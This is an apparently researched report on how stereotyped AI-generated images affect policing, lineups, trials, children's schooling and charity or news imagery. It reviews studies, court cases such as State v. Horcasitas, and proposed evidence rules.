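Suppose a database holds a million photographs, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. Each search then produces about ten false matches. If the police search with a clear photograph of the culprit, and he is in the database, his own picture should rank above the false matches. If they search with an AI-generated face, the culprit may not appear at all, and every name on the list may be wrong. Those people would also resemble the picture the witness approved, so she might well identify one of them.

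Wired reported in 2024 that a detective in California had asked for a face recognition search on a face Parabon had predicted from DNA. Some departments also search with sketches, which Wessler says is not how the technology works. *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (McFarland, 2025) mentions face recognition among the ideas the Goodyear department was working on, but does not mention a plan to run searches on generated faces.

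Police have also relied too heavily on matches from ordinary face recognition. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* found that police treated these matches as evidence of guilt, with little or no further investigation. Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026) describes a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in custody after police in North Dakota misidentified her. Neither report is about generated faces, but they suggest that police would not always catch a false match based on one.

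### Generated faces in line-ups

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's photograph among pictures of fillers, people the police know are innocent. A witness who is guessing will probably pick a filler, and the police will know that the choice is wrong. This protects innocent suspects only if their pictures do not stand out.

Police can struggle to find suitable lineup fillers, especially when the suspect has a scar or belongs to a small minority. Some German states also restrict the use of real people's faces. An image generator could make fillers that match the witness's description. Using an invented filler does not accuse anyone, unlike using a picture of a suspect.

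Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, tested this with 766 participants, who watched a video of a staged attack by four men. Each participant then saw four line-ups of six faces. Two contained one of the attackers and two contained an innocent suspect. The fillers were either photographs from a database or faces that the researchers had generated in Adobe Photoshop from short descriptions. Some participants saw all six faces together, and others saw them one at a time. These percentages come from the counts in the study:

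| | Together, AI fillers | Together, photographs | One at a time, AI fillers | One at a time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the innocent suspect | 5% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Picked a filler when the attacker was absent | 42% | 35% | 61% | 51% |
| Picked the attacker when he was present | 30% | 35% | 35% | 34% |

To separate guessing from unfairness, the researchers used a model in which the chance of picking an innocent suspect is

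$$P = (1 - d_A)\left[b + (1 - b)\,\frac{g}{n}\right]$$

Here $d_A$ is the chance that the witness realises the culprit is absent, $b$ the chance that she picks the suspect because his picture stands out, $g$ the chance that she otherwise guesses, and $n$ the number of faces. In a fair line-up, $b$ is zero and a guessing witness is equally likely to pick any face. Bell and colleagues could not distinguish $b$ from zero with AI-generated fillers, but found that $b$ was slightly above zero with photographs as fillers. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of line-up in how well participants detected the attackers.

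This is good evidence that the real photograph did not stand out in these line-ups. But all the fillers were white men, and every face was a small, cropped picture on a black background with adjusted colours. Such editing could hide the odd skin or hair that gives away a generated face, so larger, unedited pictures might give a different result. Bell and colleagues also warn that generators may draw rare features badly. MTLR's *Expanding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photographic Eyewitness Lineups*, a law-review article, discusses another study in which people largely could not tell generated faces from real ones. That study also used only white men.

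Generators can fail badly for other groups. In *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026) generated fillers by altering a suspect's photograph, used commercial software to check whether each filler still had the suspect's ethnicity, and compared their method with an earlier one.

| Suspects | Fillers with the same ethnicity, earlier method | Fillers with the same ethnicity, new method |
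|---|---|---|
| White | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Black | 17.6% | 78.9% |
| Asian | 29.1% | 53.0% |

The line-ups had seven fillers. With the earlier method, on average only about one of the seven would match a Black suspect's ethnicity, so anyone who had heard that the culprit was Black could easily pick out the suspect. With the new method, about three of an Asian suspect's seven fillers would still have the wrong ethnicity. The software also makes mistakes, and an officer could discard bad fillers, but these figures show why results for white men do not carry over to everyone.

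Dörsch and colleagues also tested hand-picked fillers from the new method on 452 people. Participants studied generated pictures of a suspect, did a short distracting task and then had to choose one of eight faces. Non-experts chose correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The researchers conclude that the line-ups were fair, but a correct choice could mean that participants remembered the face or that it stood out. The suspect was in every line-up, so the study can't show how often people would accuse an innocent suspect. It also used only one suspect for each combination of ethnicity and gender, too few to compare ethnic groups.

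Researchers can help test whether a line-up is fair by giving a description of the culprit to people who never saw him and asking them to pick him out. If they choose the suspect much more often than chance, the line-up is unfair. A team led by the psychologist Curt Carlson is now using eye tracking to study whether a real photograph attracts attention among generated ones, according to East Texas A&M University's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?*. The team had no results when the university announced the project in September 2026.

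### Comparing the two uses

The four questions from the first section show why a published picture of a suspect is riskier than a generated filler.

| Question | Published picture of a suspect | Generated filler |
|---|---|---|
| Do people take it as fact? | They may trust invented details despite the disclaimer | The witness may think the filler is a real person, which does no harm in itself |
| Does it affect an identifiable person? | Yes, anyone who happens to look like it | Yes, the suspect, if his photograph stands out |
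| Can someone find the error and undo it? | Often only after police find the culprit, and the witness's memory may have changed by then | Police can test the line-up before a witness sees it |
| How many people see it? | Possibly thousands, through social media and the news | Usually one witness, or a few |

A police department that wants to try generated faces would therefore do better to start with lineup fillers, as long as it tests them for each racial group before using them in a real case.

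## Generated images at trial

In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a manslaughter sentence because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the victim. This is the clearest finding so far that a generated image made a criminal case unfair, but the video depicted a real man and the appeal was not about a racial or gender stereotype. There is no publicly known case of a stereotyped generated image affecting a verdict or sentence. The risk seems greatest in crime reconstructions, where the attacker's appearance may come from the model. American rules of evidence could exclude such an image, but only if a lawyer or the judge noticed the problem.

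### How generated images reach a courtroom

The room for a stereotype depends on how much the model has to invent.

| Use | What the model adds | Where a stereotype could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a real recording | Detail that the camera did not capture | A blurred face takes on the race or expression that the model draws most often |
| Reconstructing an event | Faces, bodies, movements and setting | The attacker looks darker or angrier than the witness described |
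| Speaking for a dead victim | Movement, voice and manner | The likeness sounds or behaves like a typical member of a group |
| Forging evidence | Possibly everything | The forger picks a culprit who fits what jurors expect |

### An enhanced video in Washington

In 2021, a bystander in Washington state filmed a shooting on a smartphone. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders, and the ten-second recording became evidence. His lawyers also wanted to use an AI-enhanced version because their expert considered the original blurry and low-resolution, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The expert had used a Topaz Labs program popular with film-makers.

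Such software cannot recover what the camera missed. It adds pixels that look plausible, based on the videos it was trained on.

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. He applied the Frye test, which lets a jury see the results of a scientific method only if experts in the relevant field generally accept it. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, McCullough decided that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, not film-making, and forensic analysts had not accepted the program. He also expected the video to confuse the issues, muddle eyewitness testimony and cause a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

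These reasons did not concern race, but they would also apply to a face that the software had changed. In 2020, users gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University research tool that generates a sharp face to fit a blurred one. It produced the face of a white man, as James Vincent reported in The Verge. Newer tools may do better, but most consumer programs have never been validated for forensic use, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

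Validation studies would have to report errors separately for each racial group, because an average can hide failures like those Dörsch and colleagues found in line-up fillers for Asian suspects.

### A dead man's likeness in Arizona

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage incident in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. Martinson (2025) reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that ten people spoke for Pelkey at the sentencing on 1 May 2025 and nearly 50 had submitted written statements. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him addressed the court.

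Wales said in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (Kim, 2025) that she had struggled to write her own statement but could hear in her head what her brother would say. She wrote the script for his AI likeness herself. The likeness said at the start that AI had made it, and later told Horcasitas that the two men could have been friends in another life.

Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He gave the defendant 10.5 years for manslaughter, the maximum and at least a year more than prosecutors had requested. Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in court cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time. She told WBHM (*After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*) that the video had limited impact because a judge, not a jury, had seen it.

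The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. In *State v. Horcasitas*, decided on 30 September 2026, it upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The lawyer Evan Brown summarises the reasoning in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026). The court found the video unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as the victim's own, and disclosing that AI had made it did not fix the problem. Real footage of Pelkey within the video was acceptable. Because Horcasitas had not objected at sentencing, he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard, and the court found that he had.

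The judges compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier murder case. Those photographs had come close to the limit, but they recorded a real event. The court wrote that the video "crossed that line", as Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

It is unclear whether the video made the sentence longer. A forgiving victim might encourage leniency, but seeing him alive can also make his death seem a greater loss. The court could not say exactly how the video affected the sentence, but wrote that there was "no question it played a role" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026).

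Lang is due to resentence Horcasitas, and Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud. A different sentence would not prove much about the video's effect, because Lang has already seen it.

Pelkey's family had photographs and recordings of him, so the model did not have to supply his race, but it could still change how he came across. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told Good Morning America that the judge had heard a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey. Alvero and colleagues found that generators flatter white faces more than Black ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether likenesses made from photographs follow the same pattern. If they do, some families could show a judge a more appealing victim than other families could.

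### Reconstructions and forgeries

Lawyers already use computer graphics to reconstruct events as their side believes they happened. Newsday reported that a Florida judge put on a virtual-reality headset to see a confrontation from the position of a defendant who said he had waved a gun in self-defence. No published case appears to involve a reconstruction in which an image generator drew the defendant.

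Conventional animators can also draw a stereotyped attacker, but they have to choose the skin colour and expression, and a lawyer can question them about those choices. A lawyer using an image generator may type "a man threatens a shop assistant" and never notice that the prompt left those details to the model. The audits of words such as "criminal" suggest that the resulting image could be stereotyped, but they mostly tested portraits of one person, and results could differ for scenes that show an attacker and a victim together.

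Forgery is a different problem because someone intends to deceive the court. In 2025, a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, but the government later dropped the case. Brinsa (2026) stresses in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether AI produced the material.

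Few such cases are known so far, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Forgers can specify the face they want, so they do not depend on the model's default. Jurors might more readily believe a fake that fits a stereotype, but this is speculation.

### Would the rules of evidence catch a stereotype?

Suppose a shop assistant says a man leaned over the counter and demanded money. The defendant, a light-skinned Black man, admits he was there but says he only wanted a refund, so the jury has to decide whether he was threatening. Prosecutors generate a video from the assistant's account, and the model gives the man an angry face and darker skin than the defendant's.

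Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires the side offering an item to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that side claims. This is a low bar. If prosecutors say the video illustrates the assistant's testimony, she can confirm that it matches her memory, though she may be thinking of the counter and the jacket and not of the man's skin or eyebrows.

Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate evidence from a process or system by showing that it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the objection that this confuses authenticity with reliability. The video may be authentic, in that the generator produced it from her account, and still be a poor guide to how the man looked.

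Rule 403 is more useful because it lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its evidential value. The word "substantially" favours admission, but the defence has a strong argument in this example. A version with plain grey figures would show the same positions and movements, so the invented face adds risk and almost no information. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may consider alternatives when they weigh evidence under this rule.

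If the video is not evidence and only helps to explain testimony, the newer Rule 107 on illustrative aids requires a similar balancing test. Either rule helps only if someone notices the problem with the face. The defence might see immediately that the skin is too dark but accept the angry expression, particularly if it receives only the finished video. If it also had the prompt and all the rejected versions, it could show that the anger came from the model.

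Proposed Rule 707 comes closest to addressing bias directly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, revised it in May 2026. The draft covers AI output offered without an expert witness when the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The side offering it would have to show that:

- it helps the judge or jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
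- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the system applied them reliably to the case.

Using a generated image at trial would ordinarily require an expert who can explain the system and reasonable notice to the other side. A draft note lists bias "built into the underlying data or formulas" among the problems with AI evidence, so a judge could ask for an audit of how the generator depicts attackers.

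The robbery video might still fall outside the rule. If prosecutors claimed that AI had worked out the man's movements, the video would resemble an expert's opinion. If it only illustrated what the assistant said, Rule 707 would probably not apply. Lawyers could also dispute whether a video generator fits the draft's definition of AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions".

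The rule is not in force. Public comment on the first version ended in February 2026, and some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the wider effort on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

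The committee is also studying forgeries. Under a draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging that an item was fabricated with AI would first have to present evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier question whether judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the present system to work, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The draft rule would not address stereotyped faces in videos openly presented as AI-generated.

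None of these federal rules would have decided the two cases above. Puloka's case was in a state court. Horcasitas's concerned sentencing, where the federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply even in federal courts. He won on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

### Do faces and animations sway verdicts?

There is some evidence that a defendant's own face affects his punishment. For *Looking Deathworthy* (2006), Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues asked people to rate how stereotypically Black 44 Black men looked in photographs. The raters did not know that the men had been convicted of murder. All 44 had been convicted in Philadelphia of killing white people, in cases where a death sentence was possible. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the severity of the crime, 57.5% of the men in the more stereotypical half had been sentenced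 to death, compared with 24.4% in the other half. With so few cases, the margin of error on this gap is roughly 27 percentage points either way. In 118 cases with Black victims, the death-sentence rates of the two halves hardly differed.

In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes*, Wilson and Rule (2015) compared photographs of 371 men on death row in Florida with those of 371 men serving life sentences for murder. Strangers rated the men on death row as less trustworthy on average. The same pattern appeared among people who had been convicted and later exonerated, so guilt alone does not explain the difference.

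Both studies found correlations in records of real cases, and neither tested generated images. Jurors also see the real defendant throughout a trial, which may limit the effect of a short video. But a reconstruction shows the altered face at the moment of the crime, which no juror witnessed.

Experiments with ordinary computer animation show that jurors can believe a reconstruction over better evidence. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Dunn asked mock jurors whether a man had slipped or jumped from a building. A neutral animation made their verdicts more consistent with the physical evidence. When the animation showed one side's version, jurors tended to follow it even when the physical evidence contradicted it.

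Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, found that animation swayed mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident, perhaps because most people can already picture a car accident. Jurors may be able to picture a robbery just as easily, but the robber they imagine could already be a stereotype. No published experiment appears to have varied a defendant's race or expression in an AI-generated reconstruction, so the size of any effect on verdicts is unknown.

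## Generated pictures in schools

Generated pictures have already upset some pupils and parents. In workshops in Scotland, children of colour often struggled to get a picture that looked like them. In Los Angeles, a fourth grader asked a school design tool for a book cover and got images of women in lingerie. No published study appears to have tested whether stereotyped generated pictures change what children believe or what they want to become. A University of Washington study found almost no female animals in AI-written stories, but it examined the text, not the illustrations.

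### How schools and families use them

Parents use Google's Gemini Storybook to turn a prompt into a ten-page illustrated story. Pupils make posters, flyers and book covers with Adobe Express for Education, whose image generation Adobe describes as "safe for the classroom". The same generator is available in MagicSchool, a platform teachers use for lesson plans. In one of Adobe's examples, a teacher generates a picture to go with a text and asks pupils to compare it with what they imagined.

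The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) reports a survey of 780 British children aged 8 to 12, of whom 22% had used generative AI. Of these users, 43% had made fun pictures with it, or about 9% of all the children. The Independent's *Teenagers increasingly concerned about AI being used to create photos of them* reports a newer survey, which found that nearly all 8- to 17-year-olds use AI. Use has probably grown fast, although the two surveys cover different ages and may define AI differently.

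Polls cited in CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* show that most American teachers and students now use generative AI in some way. These figures do not measure how many teachers put generated pictures on slides or worksheets.

### Stories with almost no female animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six language models to continue, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. They used seven animals, four destinations and two or three randomness settings, and ran every combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories. They took the pronouns for the animal as a sign of its gender.

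Only 513 of the stories had a female animal, and about half of those animals were cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories.

| Author | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
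| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river stories only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river stories only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The last row comes from an earlier survey of 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online magazine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. But people completed only the river story, and on that story the models were about five times less likely to do so. The models also produced fewer male animals than people did, and more often used "it" or no pronoun. Among river animals with a gender, 8% of the models' were female, compared with 25% of people's.

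Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that AI companies have "basically erased" female animals by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Ordinary English may explain part of the neutrality, since people also call a bird "it" and a three-sentence story can be written without pronouns, but it doesn't explain why almost all the animals given a gender are male.

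Walsh had earlier found an imbalance in printed books too. In 300 popular children's books, most kinds of animal were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time. A family that replaces these books with generated stories may therefore still read about mostly male characters.

### From the story to its pictures

Finkley and colleagues did not test Gemini Storybook, and no published audit appears to have counted the characters in its illustrations. The pictures could weaken or strengthen the skew. If the text calls a bear "it" and the picture shows a plain bear, the child can decide the bear's gender. A bow or a cap may make the gender clear, and a human hero's gender is usually clearer than a bear's.

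Comics are closer to storybooks than the single portraits in most audits are. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators with prompts about pairs of people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist, without specifying which of them had a certain trait or role. The researchers then judged whether each picture gave that trait or role to the person a stereotype would suggest. The prompts, half in English and half in Korean, covered gender, race, disability and four other categories. The table below shows the averages for the four commercial models, which included GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. The last two rows are calculated from the published results.

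| Picture | Photo | Four-panel comic |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotype | 26% | 44% |
| Goes against it | 12% | 37% |
| Leaves it open | 62% | 18% |

Comics followed stereotypes more often than photos did, but they also contradicted them three times as often. In English, comics did both almost equally often. Park and colleagues conclude that comics bring out more bias, but when the models chose who filled a role, they were no more likely to follow the stereotype in comics than in photos. They made that choice more often in comics because a story has to give somebody the role.

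A comic's explanation of events can contain a stereotype that such counts don't capture. In one example, a truck driver fails to help because he is confused or incompetent, while an optometrist fails to because of a heavy workload. In another, a blind person needs practical assistance, while a female nurse depends emotionally on a man. These individual examples don't show how common the pattern is.

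### Scientists, classmates and history

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked children to draw a scientist. They collected 5,000 drawings in the first 11 years, and 28 of them showed a woman, according to WIAReport's *Artificial Intelligence’s Views of Women in Science Are More Biased* (2023). By 2018, about a third of the scientists in children's drawings were women. In 2023, the writer Lisa Munoz used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 photorealistic scientists, and six were women.

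A different tool can give the opposite result. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E 3 favoured women, and their sample of its images of data scientists shows only women. They noticed that OpenAI's system had changed their prompts, which may explain the skew. Two pupils using different tools for the same assignment could therefore form opposite impressions of who does science.

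In a study by Gustav Westberg and Gunhild Kvåle, DALL·E 3 drew teenagers of varied ethnicity and gender, but they all looked attractive and successful, according to Örebro University. *Disability Representations* (2024) reports that image generators showed disabled people as old, sad and in wheelchairs. Such pictures poorly represent disabled pupils, who are young and many of whom have invisible disabilities.

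In Civics of Technology's *Questioning AI Images in Teacher Education*, Matthew Deroo describes asking trainee teachers to use Microsoft Copilot and Adobe Firefly to generate pictures of classrooms with bilingual pupils. The pictures showed plausible desks and books but little sign of how the pupils used their languages. This may be partly a limit of still pictures, since a photograph of a bilingual conversation would not show much either.

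Pictures generated for history lessons can also show a diverse group of people but be historically inaccurate. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew people whose race or gender did not fit the period. No published audit appears to have tested the history pictures that schools generate.

### When the picture does not look like the child

The Alan Turing Institute also worked with the charity Children's Parliament on three days of workshops for 40 children aged 9 to 11 in two Scottish state schools. Children of colour were often frustrated or upset that the AI tools did not produce pictures representing them. Many had to refine their prompts several times, according to the workshop report, quoted by Health Populi, and children who felt unrepresented then used only traditional art materials.

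The researcher Mhairi Aitken told a conference that one girl repeatedly asked for a picture of a girl with brown skin and got a girl with white skin every time, according to Tes' *Educators told to listen to primary pupils’ views on AI* (2025). This was worse than a skewed default because the girl had stated what she wanted. A delegate objected that the technology had improved and such failures were now less likely. That is plausible for explicit requests, but recent commercial models still draw mostly white people when the prompt doesn't specify race.

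The workshops are good evidence that poor representation happens and that it hurts children. They can't show how often it happens, and the larger survey did not compare children by ethnicity. Poor representation also can't fully explain why children went back to pens and paper, because the children in general strongly preferred them. Some children enjoyed the AI tools. In Children’s Parliament's *Generative A.I Use and Children’s Rights* (2025), one child says that the idea was your own and AI "just took it out your head".

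A picture can also show a particular child a possible future. Mako's *The Mother Was Horrified* (2026) reports that a six-year-old in Israel brought home a generated picture of herself at 25, working as a nurse. Her mother had not known that the school activity used her daughter's photograph, and she questioned both the picture's message and the loss of privacy. Without the prompt, it is impossible to tell whether the job came from the model or the girl.

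### The Pippi Longstocking assignment

In December 2025, a fourth-grade class at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report about Pippi Longstocking and draw or generate a cover. One girl asked Adobe Express for Education to generate "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out". The software produced sexualised pictures of women in lingerie and bikinis, CalMatters reports. Other parents got similar results on their children's school computers.

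The prompt described Pippi accurately, but in pictures on the web "long stockings" probably occurs more often with lingerie than with children's books. Adobe said it made changes within 24 hours of hearing about the problem, but it did not answer questions about how it had vetted the tool. The case shows that a tool labelled for classrooms can produce sexualised pictures from a harmless request, though one incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

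### Why children might be more affected

Children have seen fewer scientists, lawyers and judges than adults have, so each picture may influence them more. Suppose a child has seen ten scientists, half of them women, and a lesson then shows pictures of ten more, all men. The share of women falls from 50% to 25%. For an adult who has seen a thousand scientists, half of them women, the same ten pictures lower the share to 49.5%. Beliefs don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it is reasonable to expect the pictures to influence a child more than an adult. Pupils may also trust a picture more because a teacher chose it.

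Mucher and colleagues argue that biased pictures could shape children's views of race while those views are still forming, and cite research showing that children understand race and discrimination by age seven. They also cite experiments by Sim and colleagues, but these offer little support because the participants were adults and stereotyped images did not raise their implicit bias.

Children's drawings of scientists give some indirect evidence that children learn from what they see. Pupils named television figures such as Bill Nye as influences on their idea of a scientist, according to Education Week's *Scientists Look Like What?* (2018). Their drawings also became more stereotyped with age, and 79% showed white scientists. The share of women in the drawings has grown since the 1960s, which also fits this explanation, but women entered science in large numbers over the same period, so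 pictures were only one of many influences.

A short lesson on stereotypes may help. In *Transforming Imagery*, 33 trainee primary teachers drew a scientist before and after a 25-minute session, and 30 of the second drawings were less stereotyped. The study had no control group, and the trainees could easily guess what they were expected to draw the second time. Neither this study nor the drawings show that pictures change whether a child wants to study science.

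### What school guidance covers

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, called in 2023 for a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in classrooms. Fourth graders are usually nine or ten, which is below that minimum.

California's education department published new AI guidelines a few weeks after the Pippi incident, with help from 50 teachers, administrators and experts. Under the guidelines, which districts do not have to follow, schools should involve families and consider possible harms before adopting a tool. Critics told CalMatters that the guidelines are vague about how to do this and do not explain how families can opt out. Jody Hughes, the girl's father, wants schools to stop assigning homework that uses image generators, and he sees no attempt in the guidelines to limit this.

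Knox (2026) proposes a stricter rule in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*. Schools could not sign a contract for an AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until the tool had passed a bias test designed around the pupils whom digital tools have harmed before. The rule might not cover a general design tool, which does none of these things. The Alan Turing Institute's recommendation of guidance or certification for classroom tools could cover image generators more easily.

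Such a test should use the requests that pupils and teachers make, including badly worded ones. It should also check whether the tool draws a brown-skinned girl when a child asks for one. Counting who appears in pictures of lawyers and engineers would not have revealed the problems in Scotland or Los Angeles.

### The four questions in a classroom

Pupils are more likely to take a realistic picture of a historical event as fact than a cartoon bear, especially if the teacher does not tell them that AI made it. Unlike most classroom pictures, a child's portrait of herself affects an identifiable person.

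A teacher who notices a stereotype in a generated picture can discuss it with the class. A parent who reads a child one generated story sees one male bear and has no reason to suspect a pattern. A worksheet may reach 30 pupils, while a popular storybook app or a tool licensed by a school district can repeat the same stereotype to thousands of children, though each sees different pictures.

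## Generated pictures in news and public communication

On 31 October 2025, the Fox News website reported AI-generated videos of angry food-benefit recipients as real. In January 2026, the White House posted an arrest photograph of a Black civil rights lawyer, altered to make her appear to sob. Charities and health organisations have also published stereotyped AI-generated pictures of poverty. It is not known how often ordinary news illustrations contain such stereotypes.

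A stereotyped picture can reach the public in three ways. An editor may give an image generator a neutral prompt and publish the stereotyped picture it produces. A charity may buy a stereotyped AI-generated picture from a stock library. Or someone may make a racist image on purpose. Generators that produce fewer stereotypes would help the editor, and stricter buying rules would help the charity, but neither would stop someone who makes a racist image deliberately.

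### Black doctors and white children

In 2023, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev tried to reverse a familiar image from global health campaigns, in which a white doctor helps suffering Black children. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford University, his team used Midjourney 5.1, a commercial image generator. They described the results in The Lancet Global Health. One prompt was "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". Midjourney nearly always drew the children as Black. Michigan Public (2023) reports that it drew the doctors as white in 22 of more than 350 images.

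Midjourney got the doctors' race right about 94% of the time, but it hardly ever showed a Black doctor with a white patient.

Alenichev's prompts named the race of both the doctors and the children, so his test measured something different from audits of neutral prompts. An ordinary technical fault may explain part of his result. Generators sometimes apply a word to everything in a scene, so "Black African" may have affected the children as well as the doctors. A researcher could check this by asking for white doctors and Black children. If the generator also made the children white just as often, the fault would be general. Otherwise, a stereotype would be the better explanation. Alenichev says he wasn't designing a rigorous study.

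He was still presenting Midjourney pictures in February 2026 that reverted to a white doctor despite such a prompt, according to Sadki (2026). The pictures may come from his older tests, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Scimex's *AI images of doctors may be reinforcing stereotypes* describes a test from December 2025 in which a researcher asked ChatGPT for headshots of British and American doctors in various specialties. The researcher started a new chat for each request and kept the first picture, much as a hurried editor might. Six of the 24 doctors were women, all in paediatrics or obstetrics and gynaecology. Among the eight American doctors, the six men were white and the two women belonged to ethnic minorities.

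About half of British doctors are women, but only four of the 16 British pictures showed one. Chance alone would produce four or fewer about 4% of the time. The choice of specialties also matters, because fewer women work in some, such as surgery. The American sample is too small to compare with the workforce.

The setting of a picture can also be stereotyped. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study in which people from several countries judged generated images, a model often placed Western children in museums but African children mostly in schools, a difference that counting faces would not reveal. Not all participants objected to such pictures. A South African woman thought a picture of children in a Congolese village reflected daily life in rural Africa, while a British woman noticed how "regimented" the African children looked.

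### Poverty for sale

Critics use the term "poverty porn" for pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or donations. Many charities have rules against it. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI version "poverty porn 2.0".

Stock libraries sell many AI-generated "poverty porn" pictures. *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) describes skeletal infants, "Asian children" swimming in rivers of waste, and white volunteers embracing grateful African children. A seller offers one picture of a mother and child "amidst the chaos of war in Africa" for awareness campaigns, but the café behind them is undamaged.

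These pictures appeal to charities because they cost little, require no travel, and can keep vulnerable people anonymous, as *The elephant in the room*, a 2024 article by Alenichev's group, acknowledges. Benest adds that recent cuts to aid budgets have put fundraisers under pressure. He still considers the pictures exploitative, because they draw on the lives of real communities even if no individual posed for them.

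Using a generated picture in a charity appeal spares a real person the embarrassment of appearing in it. But a generator can fill the whole frame with what donors expect, while a photographer in a village can record only what is there, such as a phone shop or bored teenagers. Photographers can also choose stereotyped scenes. Some panellists at the discussion Sadki describes questioned whether real photography is inherently ethical, and generators probably learned partly from charities' own pictures.

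The evidence that stereotyped pictures are for sale is stronger than the evidence that charities buy them. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) names Plan International, a children's charity, and the World Health Organization among the organisations that have produced stereotyped AI images of Black children. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that such images are rapidly replacing photographs of extreme poverty. Benest, who is more cautious, considers it unclear how much charities use AI stock images, but he is certain that they increasingly generate pictures themselves.

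A stock library can spread a stereotype further than a single editor can, because it can sell the same picture to hundreds of customers who would have got different pictures by writing their own prompts. Sellers also have a reason to upload more of whatever sells, so a buyer searching for "African child" may find mostly stereotyped pictures. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, seeing mostly stereotyped pictures made people more likely to choose a stereotyped one.

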